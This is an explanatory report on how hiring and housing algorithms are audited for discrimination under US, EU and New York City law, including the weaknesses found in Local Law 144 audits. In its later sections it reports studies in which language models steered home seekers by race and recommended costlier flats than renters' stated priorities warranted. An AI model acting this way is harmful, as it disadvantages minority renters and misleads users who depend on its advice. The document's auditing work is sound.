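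On 8 October, the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants by criminal history, according to Colvin (2026), *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*. In a separate step that month, it submitted for White House review a plan to withdraw the 1978 Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. That withdrawal does not appear to be final.

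Constangy's *The Big Ten*, a law firm's summary of the EEOC's plans, lists a separate proposal to end the record-keeping requirements that accompany the Guidelines. The requirements still apply for now. According to DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, the government renewed its approval for them in June 2026, until June 2029. Auditors can't calculate selection rates if employers don't keep records of who applied.

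### What the retreat leaves in place

Disparate impact is still part of Title VII, and American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* points out that neither an agency nor the president can repeal a law passed by Congress. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion isn't a court ruling, and it binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Job applicants can still bring their own lawsuits against employers.

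The opinion also doesn't cover age discrimination claims, such as the one against Workday. The Office of Legal Counsel explains that the Constitution doesn't treat age like race, so disparate-impact claims based on age don't raise the same problems. Workday's critics and defenders still disagree about many of the issues in the opinion.

Renters can rely on Inclusive Communities (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, though it warned against holding anyone liable for a statistical gap alone. Calkins and Walz note in *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*, an article for the apartment industry, that federal courts have long applied the Act to discriminatory effects as well as intentional discrimination.

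National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the DOJ opinion doesn't eliminate state claims, so the California claims against Workday can continue. On 17 September, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance saying they would continue to enforce federal and state civil rights protections. The guidance covers employment and housing, among other areas, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026).

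A company operating nationwide may therefore receive conflicting advice. The FTC says its policy doesn't override state law, but warns that complying with state law won't necessarily protect a company from the FTC. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former agency leaders consider the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion a risk to employers. An employer who stops checking for unequal outcomes because of the opinion could still lose a private lawsuit.

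But private lawsuits are a poor substitute for federal investigations, because few rejected applicants can obtain the records of everyone else who applied. Georgetown Law's *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* warns that HUD's change may narrow one of the few remaining ways to challenge structural barriers to housing. The delivery company's distance rule is no more lawful than it was in 2024, but a federal agency is now much less likely to investigate it.

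### Indirect discrimination in the European Union

EU law calls the same idea indirect discrimination. It occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people with a protected trait at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. As in US disparate-impact law, the complainant doesn't have to prove intent. The French and Dutch rulings against Meta's advertising system both found indirect discrimination.

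The main difference for an auditor is who must address alternatives to the rule. In the United States, the applicant must show that an equally effective alternative exists. In the EU, once the applicant has established a presumption of discrimination, the employer must justify the rule, which includes showing that it is necessary. If travel time predicted equally well who stays, the delivery company would struggle to show that it needs the distance rule. An EU employer therefore has more reason to ask an auditor to look for alternatives before anyone complains.

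The EU's AI Act will require vendors of high-risk systems, including software for selecting job applicants, to examine their training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. An amendment that the National Law Review described in July 2026 postpones this requirement for hiring software until December 2027. The law on indirect discrimination still applies in the meantime, so applicants can already bring complaints about hiring software.

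### What could settle the disagreement

In the United States, the most important ruling would be a Supreme Court decision on whether disparate-impact liability under Title VII is constitutional. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in Ricci that the court was only postponing this question. The Office of Legal Counsel expects its view to prevail, partly because of Louisiana v. Callais (2026), in which the court limited a voting rights law to cases with a strong inference of intentional discrimination. But the court has not applied that limit to Title VII.

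If it did, a low impact ratio could still help prove intent, but an applicant could no longer win by showing only that a practice had an unjustified effect. Auditors would need to look harder for evidence of why a company chose a tool and whether it knew about the gap. If the court upheld the current law, auditors could focus on whether the tool predicts good work and whether a better alternative exists.

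A narrower ruling, such as a judgment on whether Workday's tools discriminate, could help more in practice because it might show how much evidence a company needs to justify an algorithm's score.

Research could settle other parts of the disagreement. If vendors let auditors search for alternatives to their commercial tools, the results would show how often a company can narrow a gap without losing accuracy or treating anyone differently. If companies usually can, the two sides would disagree much less. Otherwise, employers and lawmakers will have to decide how much accuracy they would give up for a smaller gap.

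The federal retreat may also let researchers test the fear that the threat of liability leads employers to use quotas. They could compare employers in states that still enforce disparate-impact law with similar employers in states that don't. If the fear is justified, employers in the first group should adjust their results by race or sex more often. The delivery company could test its distance rule much sooner by hiring some drivers who live more than 10 km away and seeing how long they stay.

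## Do mandated bias audits find what they are told to look for?

People who disagree about whether an unequal outcome is a harm can still agree that an audit should measure it correctly. New York City's Local Law 144 is a good test of whether mandated audits do this because it specifies one narrow harm, a gap in selection or scoring rates by sex, race, or the two combined. Auditors have worked under the law since July 2023, long enough for researchers and the state government to check the results.

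### What 116 audits reported

Gerchick and colleagues tried to collect every audit published under the law up to early November 2024. The city kept no public register, so six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching the websites of employers, vendors and auditors. Some companies erased old results by posting each new audit at the same web address.

The researchers found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one job as one audit. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, so auditors working under the law find gaps and companies publish them. All of the low ratios came from the tables for race or for race and sex combined, and none came from comparing all men with all women. This suggests that the city was right to require the combined table.

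The 53% figure doesn't mean that half of the tools are biased. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, covered 13 different reports, and 96% of their 386 ratios were above 0.8. The two findings are compatible because those reports averaged about 30 ratios each, so if 4% are low, there is slightly more than one low ratio per report on average. Some low ratios will also be due to chance in small groups.

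Auditors didn't agree on how to calculate the ratio. Under the law's definition it can't exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1. Most of these came from one firm, DCI Consulting Group, whose way of combining data sometimes meant that the comparison group wasn't the most successful one. The ratios in two employers' tables may therefore measure different things.

### Applicants whose race or sex is unknown

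In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Several audits lacked this information for a large majority of applicants. The published ratios leave out anyone whose race or sex was unknown.

Gerchick and colleagues worked out how far the missing people could move a ratio. Suppose a group has $n$ known applicants, of whom $s$ passed, and there are another $x$ applicants whose group is unknown. The group's selection rate is lowest if all $x$ people belong to it and all of them failed. It is highest if all $x$ belong to it and all of them passed:

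$$\frac{s}{n+x} \le \text{selection rate} \le \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

Dividing both ends by the highest reported rate of any group gives the range for the impact ratio.

Suppose a tool passes 200 of 400 men and 90 of 200 women, and another 60 applicants didn't state their sex. The published ratio for women, which leaves out those 60, is 45% divided by 50%, or 0.90. If all 60 were women who failed, the tool passed 90 of 260 women, or 34.6%, and the ratio is 0.69. If all 60 were women who passed, women's pass rate is 57.7% and the ratio is 1.15. The same published table could come from a tool that fails the four-fifths rule or one that favours women.

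Among the audits that disclosed how many people were missing, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under this worst-case assumption. The researchers acknowledge that this test is extreme, because the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. It especially affects the ratios for small groups. Many audits included very few Native Hawaiian applicants or none, so with even a little missing data, their ratio could have been almost anything.

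The researchers also tried a milder assumption, that the missing applicants were split among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones. In the example, a third of the 60 would be women. If those 20 women all failed, the tool would have passed 90 of 220 women, and the ratio would be 0.82. On this assumption, the share of ratios that could be below 0.8 falls from 70% to 28%.

Even the milder figure may understate the uncertainty, because the calculation leaves the other groups' rates unchanged. If the 40 missing men in the example had all passed, the men's rate would rise to 54.5% and the women's ratio would fall to 0.75. The researchers also doubt that people who leave the question blank resemble those who answer it. Both percentages show how often a reassuring ratio might have looked different if everyone had answered, not how many tools have an adverse impact.

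### Pooled, duplicated and invented data

Three-quarters of the 44 reports used historical data, meaning records of real applicants. But the law lets auditors pool records from several employers, so a company can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. In 62% of the audits they couldn't identify the job, so they couldn't check individual positions for gaps like those at pymetrics.

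The researchers also noticed that audits of HireVue's tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to include some of the same analyses. For instance, figures in Pfizer's 2023 table for men and women matched those in Burlington's table for interns and new graduates. None of the reports explained the overlap. Pooling data from several employers could explain it, and the law allows that, but a job seeker who reads both reports would think that two employers had each produced reassuring results.

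The researchers found such duplicates only in audits by DCI. Some of DCI's reports also gave the same figures for a group under two different pass marks.

About one report in six used test data, which the law allows when there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit. The city's rules define test data only as data that isn't historical, and some auditors interpreted this very loosely. At least one generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Random numbers don't depend on race or sex, so in a large sample about half of each group will score above the median. Every ratio will then be close to 1.00, even if the real tool rejects every woman who applies.

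### Why a missing audit doesn't prove a breach

Most employers have not published an audit. Wright and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would. Only 18 employers had posted an audit, and 13 had posted the notice telling applicants that the employer uses an automated tool. Gerchick and colleagues later found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500.

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgment, so employers without an audit aren't necessarily breaking it. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If two companies buy the same résumé-scoring software, one that bases 60% of its decision on the score needs an audit, while one that gives equal weight to the score and an interview can argue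 that it doesn't. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered, and outsiders have no formal way to challenge that decision.

Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that nobody outside a company can tell whether it is obeying the law. The compliance rate was 100% if only 18 of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covers, but 9% if 200 did. If nobody can find an audit on an employer's website, the employer may not use such a tool, may never have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have posted the audit where nobody can find it. Some employers have stopped using these tools because of the law, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

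Other employers may have done an audit and decided not to publish it. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, which Wright and colleagues calculate as $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.70 would help the plaintiff. No federal agency has promised to protect employers who publish. Employers with bad results therefore have the strongest reason to withhold them, so published audits may well show better results than unpublished ones.

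### What the state found when it checked the city

In theory the city could find out who is hiding results, but its enforcement of the law has been criticized. The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement up to June 2025 "ineffective" in a review published on 2 December 2025. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

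Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, the firm behind the duplicated results. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, they explain that the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. The city hasn't accepted that all 17 are real violations. Still, a difference of 1 to 17 on the same documents suggests that the department hadn't read them closely. It had a formal workbook for such reviews but didn't use it, and it didn't consult the city's technology office.

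The department's choice of companies was a bigger weakness. All 32 had already published an audit, and their names came from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. So the review could not have caught an employer that used a covered tool without publishing an audit.

The department mostly waited for complaints. It received two about automated hiring tools during the period, according to Hoodline (2026). The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by calling the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Wright and colleagues had understood that the law didn't let the department investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller found that the department could do so and rarely did.

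The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. But it was unlikely to see much evidence, because most applicants don't know that software was used to assess them, and those who do may not get through when they phone to complain. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, promising to track complaints properly and check that companies renew their audits each year. It refused to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the possible violations the Comptroller had found.

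The department has changed since it gave this answer. Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner early in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decision-making is one of its early priorities. In the autumn Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. It's unclear whether the department has fined anyone under Local Law 144.

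New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders research on how automated employment tools affect employees. A separate bill, introduced in May, would create an office with an online portal to take complaints about AI and recommend enforcement action. The office would help people who know they have something to complain about, but not applicants rejected by a tool they were never told about.

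### The case for a minimum test

Defenders of the law can argue that a minimum test is better than none. Gerchick and colleagues are severe critics, but they could study these audits only because the law made companies publish them. Many of the faults this revealed are easy to fix. The law has also created a market for auditors and a chance to try out methods before other governments copy them.

Auditors can also fairly say that they can use only the data they are given. The law doesn't guarantee them access to a tool or its records, and the auditors Groves and colleagues interviewed described serious difficulty getting the data they needed. Auditors can't make applicants state their race, and the rules don't let them guess it.

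This defence covers what auditors measured, but not what some auditors and vendors went on to claim. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit didn't appear to show how many applicants were in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool on anything.

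A weak test can do harm if people mistake it for a strong one. A rejected applicant who reads that the tool passed its audit may drop a justified complaint, and an employer may stop looking for problems. Defenders of the minimum test are right only if people reading each audit can clearly see how little it covers.

It's also hard to say whether applicants gain when an employer abandons its software to avoid an audit, because that depends on whether the recruiters who take over are fairer than the software. Correspondence tests have often found discrimination by human recruiters, and Wright and colleagues point out that no law requires employers to disclose it.

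### What an audit should disclose

Most of the faults Gerchick and colleagues found would be easier to spot if every audit had to report the same basic facts. The table is based on their recommendations for future laws.

| What the audit should disclose | What a reader could then judge |
|---|---|
| The tool's version and the date the employer first used it | Whether this year's figures describe the same tool as last year's |
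| Where the data came from, when, and how the auditor combined it | Whether the ratios describe this employer's applicants or somebody else's |
| The pass marks that employers actually use | Whether the ratio reflects who gets an interview |
| Results for applicants of unknown race or sex, and the range of possible ratios | How much the missing answers could matter |
| Who at the company reviewed the results, and how it decides what to change | Whether anyone is responsible for acting on a bad ratio |

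Some of these would take almost no work, because the employer already knows how many of the applicants of unknown sex passed. In the earlier example, if 30 of those 60 applicants passed, the women's ratio would be at least 0.73, compared with a minimum of 0.69 when the auditor doesn't know how many passed. That is a modest gain, but the auditor could also see whether people who don't state their sex pass less often than everyone else.

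Gerchick and colleagues want companies to submit audits in a standard format to a public register and keep old audits online. They also want employers to register an audit before using a tool, with clear penalties for those who don't. Because auditors and vendors already announce verdicts, the researchers recommend publishing guidelines for reaching them. They don't think these measures would be enough, partly because an audit of a single tool misses how it interacts with other tools and with recruiters.

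Stricter disclosure rules could also lead to fewer audits. An audit that reveals more is more useful to someone suing the employer, which gives the employer more reason to decide that its tool falls outside the law. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by making employers register every hiring tool, including those they consider exempt, and give the reason for each exemption. If a company claimed an exemption because it gives equal weight to the score and the interview, an inspector could then ask it to prove that it does.

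### The end of the federal workforce report

All of these fixes depend on records of applicants' race and sex, which may become scarcer. Local Law 144 takes its categories from the EEO-1, the federal workforce report, and requires a ratio for each category that employers must report on that form.

In July, the EEOC (2026) proposed abolishing the EEO-1 report and five related ones. On 8 December the commissioners voted 2–1 to end the EEO-1 requirement, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). The chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the reports raise constitutional problems and that some companies had used the figures to justify hiring or promoting people by race or sex. She said the agency could still subpoena the data when it needed to. Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against the change, said that erasing the data would not erase discrimination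 and would make it harder to prove.

The vote doesn't repeal New York's law. Employment Law Worldview (2026) noted that the EEOC's plan would not affect state and local reporting rules. But the city's rules refer to categories that federal law will no longer require anyone to report, so an employer might argue that it has nothing left to calculate. The city could prevent this by writing the categories into its own rules.

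The effect on applicants' records is harder to predict. The EEO-1 covers only employees, so abolishing it doesn't delete any applicant's answers. But the EEO-1 gave large employers a reason to keep everyone's race and sex in standard categories, and some may now stop asking. The EEOC also plans to end the record-keeping duty that accompanies the 1978 Guidelines.

Suppose half of the people who stated their sex in the earlier example had left it out. The auditor now knows that the tool passed 100 of 200 men and 45 of 100 women, but nothing about the other 360 applicants. The published ratio is still 0.90, but on the worst-case assumptions the true figure could be anywhere from 0.20 to 1.76.

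## Does one list of harms fit both hiring and housing?

Local Law 144 applies to employers, so a New York landlord who rejects renters based on a score doesn't have to publish an impact ratio. If lawmakers extended the law by replacing "employer" with "landlord" throughout, the new audits would catch some harms in housing but miss others that have no close equivalent in hiring.

Many landlords already use such scores. In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *2025 Fair Housing Trends Report*, Akinwumi (2025) cites TechEquity surveys in which almost two-thirds of the landlords surveyed in California, and about 60% in Georgia and North Carolina, had received screening reports with an AI-generated score or recommendation. The *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (National Fair Housing Alliance, 2026) calls 2025 "The Year of Institutional Adoption and Deregulation" and covers AI incidents as well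 as the use of AI by federal housing agencies and estate agents.

### The case for a common list

One argument for a single list is that the law forbids similar harms in hiring and housing. Title VII and the Fair Housing Act both forbid treating people differently because of race or sex. The Supreme Court has also accepted disparate-impact claims under both laws, although HUD now wants to delete its own rule on them.

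An auditor can also use the same statistics for a tenant-screening tool as for a hiring tool, calculating an impact ratio and testing whether chance explains the gap. The 0.8 threshold applies less readily to housing because federal agencies wrote it for employers.

Courts already accept statistical evidence about renters. Akinwumi describes a case against Pelican Management and other New York landlords, whose minimum-income rules excluded renters with housing subsidies. A housing group argued that the rules also had a disparate impact on disabled applicants. The group won $240,540 in compensation and $750,000 in punitive damages. In January 2025, an appeals court upheld the judgment and rejected the landlords' objection to the group's statistics.

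Correspondence tests transfer easily to housing because housing groups have long used a version of them. In a paired test, two people with similar incomes and needs but different races approach the same landlord or estate agent, and the organiser compares the offers they receive. An auditor can test a letting agent's chatbot in the same way by sending it the same enquiry under different names.

### Where renting differs from hiring

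An employer hires a person, but a landlord usually accepts a household, whose members may differ in sex or race. The auditor therefore has to decide whether to count the household once, count each adult, or use only the person who filled in the form, and the choice can change the ratio.

Families with children are a protected group in housing, so housing auditors must also test for this trait, which most hiring audits ignore. An auditor can compare a mother and her two children with three adults who have the same total income and want the same flat. This is better than comparing the mother with a woman who lives alone, because that would also change the size of the household, and a landlord may have a good reason not to put three people in a studio flat.

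Some state and local laws also forbid landlords to discriminate by source of income, which protects renters who pay with vouchers. Private housing groups recorded 2,189 complaints about this in 2024, more than the 1,786 about familial status that private groups and government agencies recorded combined.

Record-keeping rules also differ. Employers must still keep the data needed to calculate selection rates, at least until the EEOC ends that duty, but most private landlords have no similar obligation. An auditor may have to combine decisions from many small landlords to get a useful sample, and compare applicants for similar flats to avoid the pooling problem.

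### When equal treatment is the fault

The SafeRent case shows how a test borrowed from hiring can give the wrong answer. The plaintiffs objected that SafeRent's score relied on credit history and ignored housing vouchers, although a public agency pays much of a voucher holder's rent directly to the landlord. They argued that this hurt Black and Hispanic renters most, because these renters tend to have lower credit scores and are more likely to use vouchers.

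SafeRent denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay about $2.3 million, including legal fees. For five years, it generally had to stop giving landlords scores for applicants with vouchers. An independent organisation acceptable to the plaintiffs had to validate any new score for these applicants before SafeRent could introduce it. The settlement therefore made a validity audit a condition of selling such a score, which Local Law 144 does not do for hiring tools.

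If the plaintiffs were right that SafeRent's score did not account for vouchers, an auditor who submitted the same application with and without a voucher would have received the same score both times. Equal scores are the desired result when an auditor changes only the applicant's name, but here they would reveal a fault, because a voucher makes the rent much more likely to be paid.

A minimum-income rule illustrates the problem. Suppose a woman who earns $1,800 a month applies for a flat that rents for $2,000, and her voucher would pay $1,500 of that. A landlord who requires an income of three times the full rent would reject her because she earns less than $6,000. If the landlord applied the same rule to the $500 she would pay herself, she would need only $1,500 and would qualify.

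The auditor should therefore check that mentioning the voucher helps her when it should. The auditor should also check separately that mentioning it doesn't lead the tool to offer her fewer flats or worse terms.

In a $1,050,000 settlement with New York City's human rights commission and a housing group, the owners of the Parkchester apartments agreed to stop applying credit-history requirements to applicants with rental assistance, according to Akinwumi.

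### What renters complain about

Identical treatment can also harm disabled renters. The Fair Housing Act requires landlords to make reasonable exceptions to their rules for these renters, such as allowing an assistance animal in a building that bans pets.

Disability is by far the most common subject of housing discrimination complaints in the United States. Akinwumi reports 32,321 complaints in 2024, some naming more than one trait.

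| Trait | Complaints in 2024 | Share of all complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Disability | 17,645 | 54.6% |
| Race | 5,034 | 15.6% |
| Sex | 2,304 | 7.1% |
| National origin | 1,836 | 5.7% |
| Familial status | 1,786 | 5.5% |

Most audits of screening software cover race and sex, including the tables that Local Law 144 requires and the name tests on language models. But disability accounts for more than twice as many housing complaints as race and sex combined.

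The gap is a good reason to test for disability, but it doesn't show that half of the harm done by housing software falls on disabled people. *No Data, No Funding, No Enforcement* (2026), an article by the US disability rights organisation DREDF, describes complaints about landlords who refuse a ramp, an assistance animal or a move to a ground-floor flat, and about developers whose new buildings disabled people can't use. People rather than software make most of these decisions, and many concern tenants who have already moved in.

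People are also more likely to complain about harms they can see. A renter knows when a landlord refuses a ramp, but not when a website steers them away from a neighbourhood. The smaller number of complaints about race is therefore weak evidence that steering is rare.

Changes over time are even harder to interpret. Housing groups and the Justice Department recorded 20,805 complaints in 2025, of which 11,543 (55%) concerned disability, up from 51% in 2024 from the same sources. But HUD and the state and local agencies it funds did not supply their figures for 2025, so that year's total can't be compared with the full 32,321.

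Complaining has also become harder. HUD now accepts complaints only through its website, which Akinwumi expects to deter disabled people and those with poor internet access. In *NFHA strongly condemns HUD’s rollback of rights for disabled residents*, Smith (2026) criticises a HUD order that NFHA says can cause the deadline for some disability complaints to pass before the resident has moved in. If complaints fell after such changes, an auditor couldn't conclude that landlords or their software had improved.

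An auditor can use the complaints to choose situations to test. Suppose a letting agent's chatbot answers enquiries for a building that bans pets. The auditor sends three versions of the same message, from a renter with no animal, a renter with a pet dog and a renter with an assistance dog. The chatbot should offer a viewing to the first and third renters and explain the ban to the second. It fails the test if it turns away both dog owners, even though it has applied the same rule to each.

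### Why a selection rate can't detect steering

The impact ratio cannot detect steering because nobody is rejected. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white home seekers each ask a chatbot to suggest five neighbourhoods. Everyone gets five suggestions, so both groups have a selection rate of 100% and the ratio is 1.00. But 80 of the Black home seekers might get five neighbourhoods on the south side of the city, compared with 20 of the white home seekers. To detect this, the auditor must record which neighbourhoods the chatbot suggests to each person.

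One way to measure steering is to calculate how often a model recommends each area to a group of buyers, and then check whether those recommendations follow the area's racial makeup. Spearman's correlation does this by comparing two rankings:

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of areas and $d$ is the difference between an area's two ranks. A value of 1 means the rankings match exactly, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

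Suppose five areas are 80%, 60%, 40%, 20% and 10% Black, and a model recommends them to Black buyers in 90%, 60%, 70%, 30% and 10% of its answers. The two rankings differ only in the order of the second and third areas, so $\sum d^2$ is 2 and the rank correlation $\rho$ is 0.9. This looks like steering, but the auditor also needs the figures for white buyers. If the model recommends each area to them just as often, the high correlation isn't evidence of steering.

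### Language models as estate agents

*Racial Steering by Large Language Models* (Liu, So and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 with 168,000 requests for advice on renting or buying in the ten largest US cities where minorities form the majority. The requests varied the home seeker's race, sex, sexuality, family status and source of income. GPT-4 steered people by race and directed minority home seekers to neighbourhoods with fewer opportunities. When a request didn't mention race, GPT-4's suggestions most resembled those it gave white people. OpenAI has replaced GPT-4 several times since, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

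Samad, Lam and colleagues extended the test to seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (June 2026). They told each model to act as an experienced estate agent and suggest five ZIP codes to a homebuyer moving from another state. The request described the buyer as Black, Hispanic or white, or didn't mention race. The test covered Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles and New York.

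The study collected 20,160 answers to requests with three levels of detail. The first level gave only the city and, in most cases, the buyer's race. The second added one of four sets of preferences, such as good schools and a safe community, or a fixed budget and a short commute. The third also told the model to infer the buyer's priorities before answering.

The table shows the number of statistically significant correlations between how often a model recommended an area and the share of its residents who belonged to the buyer's group. Each row covers 84 combinations of model, city and level of detail.

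| Buyer | Towards areas with more of the buyer's group | Away from those areas | No significant correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 17 | 2 | 65 |
| Hispanic | 7 | 10 | 67 |
| White | 26 | 1 | 57 |

The last column includes a few cases where Gemini 2.0 Flash suggested too few different ZIP codes to white buyers for the researchers to calculate a correlation. Chance alone would produce about 13 significant results in 252 tests, far fewer than the 63 found. Still, most combinations showed no significant pattern.

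The high count for white buyers is hard to interpret because a model that sends everyone to mostly white areas would also produce it. In Houston, some models recommended mostly white areas to Black and Hispanic buyers when the models had to infer the buyers' priorities. The clearest evidence of steering comes from Chicago, where GPT-4o and Claude treated families with identical preferences differently. They directed Black families to mostly Black ZIP codes on the South Side, often with few opportunities, and the other families mainly to the North Side.

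Samad and colleagues conclude that adding preferences generally led more models to steer, but their figures show an increase only in steering away from the buyer's own group. Across the three levels of detail, the number of significant correlations towards the buyer's own group was 17, 17 and 16, while the number pointing away from it was 1, 8 and 4. The requests with preferences also produced four times as many answers for each city and group, which may have made weaker patterns easier to detect.

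The wording of buyers' preferences seemed to affect steering. Outside Houston, buyers who asked for a fixed budget and a short commute rarely got steered suggestions. The model has more room to interpret words such as "safety" and "community" differently for different buyers, so an auditor should include them in test prompts.

The results also varied by city. In Los Angeles, three of the seven models steered Black buyers towards areas with more Black residents when given only the buyer's race, compared with one model in each of the other cities. In Houston, adding preferences reversed the direction of steering for Black buyers. An auditor who tested a national housing chatbot in only one city could therefore wrongly pass or fail it.

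Auditors can't replace these local tests with a general test of a model's attitudes. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) gave models a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure racism in people. It then asked them to choose neighbourhoods for home seekers who differed only by race, from a fixed list of 20 in each city. Models that gave less racist answers on the questionnaire tended to steer home seekers by race more than the others did.

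### Whether the advice serves the renter

All these tests compare groups, so they can't show whether anyone got good advice. In September 2026, Lo tested models for bad advice by giving them a list of real flats with known rents and commuting times (*Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum*, 2026).

Lo tested GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on 150 invented renters in New York City, each with a maximum rent, a maximum commute and a minimum number of bedrooms. For each renter, the model had to recommend five flats from a list of 120, of which 40 met all the requirements and 80 narrowly missed one. The 9,945 requests cost $57.

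The models followed the requirements well. When GPT-5.6 Luna got a plain request, 1.8% of its recommendations broke a requirement, compared with 66.6% for flats picked at random. But for 39% of its recommendations, another flat on the same list was better on at least one of rent, distance and number of bedrooms, and no worse on the others. Across the two OpenAI models, the better flat was typically $900 a month cheaper and 3.5 minutes closer.

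A renter might pay more for a quieter or larger flat, and many listings didn't give the floor area. Lo therefore also told the model that rent mattered most. The model then recommended flats that were $646 a month cheaper than those it recommended when commuting mattered most, but their rents were still $606 above those of the five cheapest suitable flats. Unlisted advantages do little to justify that gap, because the renter had put rent first.

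The model left out the cheapest flat more often when it was given a longer list. When Lo showed it only suitable flats, the cheapest one appeared in 93.7% of answers for lists of ten but 53.5% for lists of eighty. The dollar figures may not apply to most renters, because Lo's listings were mostly expensive.

Lo also tested whether the renter's identity mattered. Each request came in four versions: with no name, with a white-sounding name, with a Black-sounding name, or with a mention of a housing voucher. Of 48 planned comparisons, only one showed a significant difference, and it slightly favoured voucher holders. Another 105 comparisons of the recommended flats' neighbourhoods showed no significant difference.

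This is reassuring only about large differences. Lo estimates that the main test would very likely have detected a rent gap of more than about $350 a month but would have missed one of $50. The test might also have missed a gap of $300 a month, which would cost a renter $3,600 a year.

Lo's result doesn't contradict the steering found by Samad and colleagues, because the two studies differ in several ways. Lo used newer models, signalled race through names instead of stating it, and had the models choose from a fixed list instead of a whole city. The fixed list may not be the main reason the results differ, since the models given the racism questionnaire also chose from a fixed list. An auditor could test its effect by asking the same model to choose from a fixed list and from a whole city.

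An audit that only compared groups would have passed these models, even though they recommended expensive housing to every group. The closest equivalent in hiring to checking the advice itself is testing whether the tool picks good employees. A housing auditor can immediately compare the recommendations with the listed rents, but an employer may wait a year to learn whether a new employee was a good choice.

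### Adverts that some renters never see

Auditors can't detect skewed advertising from selection rates either. In 2019, Korolova and other researchers bought housing adverts on Facebook and gave them all the same target audience. Facebook reported where people saw an advert but not their race, so the researchers used voter records to build an audience of Black users in some regions and white users in others. They then swapped the regions to rule out geography as the explanation. Adverts with different pictures and text still reached different racial mixes.

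Auditing job adverts took an extra step, because men and women may differ in their qualifications. In 2021, Korolova and two colleagues compared adverts for jobs that needed similar skills, such as delivering pizza and delivering groceries. They found a skew by sex on Facebook that qualifications couldn't explain, but no similar skew on LinkedIn.

Meta's 2022 settlement with the US government set targets for the gap between the people eligible to see a housing advert and the people who saw it. The targets covered most housing adverts. By the end of 2023, the gap had to be 10% or less for 91.7% of those adverts by sex and for 81% by estimated race. Meta also promised to extend the system it built to meet these housing targets to US adverts for jobs and credit.

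The settlement doesn't cover every advert or trait. It set targets for sex and race but not for disability or familial status, and court oversight was due to last only until June 2026. Global Witness found the skewed job adverts in Europe, where the settlement doesn't apply. In Washington, D.C., a court has let a lawsuit over Meta's delivery of college adverts proceed.

### Which tests to keep and which to build

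The same list of harms works for the parts of renting that resemble hiring, mainly the decision to accept or reject an applicant, but the auditor still has to adapt the groups and records it examines. The other harms on the list need tests designed for housing.

| Harm to renters | What the auditor can take from hiring | What the auditor must add |
|---|---|---|
| A tool rejects one group more often | Selection rates and significance tests | A rule for counting households, and records from many landlords |
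| A trait changes the answer | Pairs of applications with different names | Pairs that differ in having children but not in household size or income |
| A score ignores vouchers | Tests of validity | A check that the voucher improves the score when it should |
| A landlord's software refuses a reasonable exception | Trials by disabled testers | Requests to which the right answer is different treatment |
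| A chatbot steers people | Random assignment of names | A comparison of the places it suggests, city by city |
| A chatbot overlooks cheaper flats | The principle of testing whether a tool works | A list of flats with known rents and commutes |
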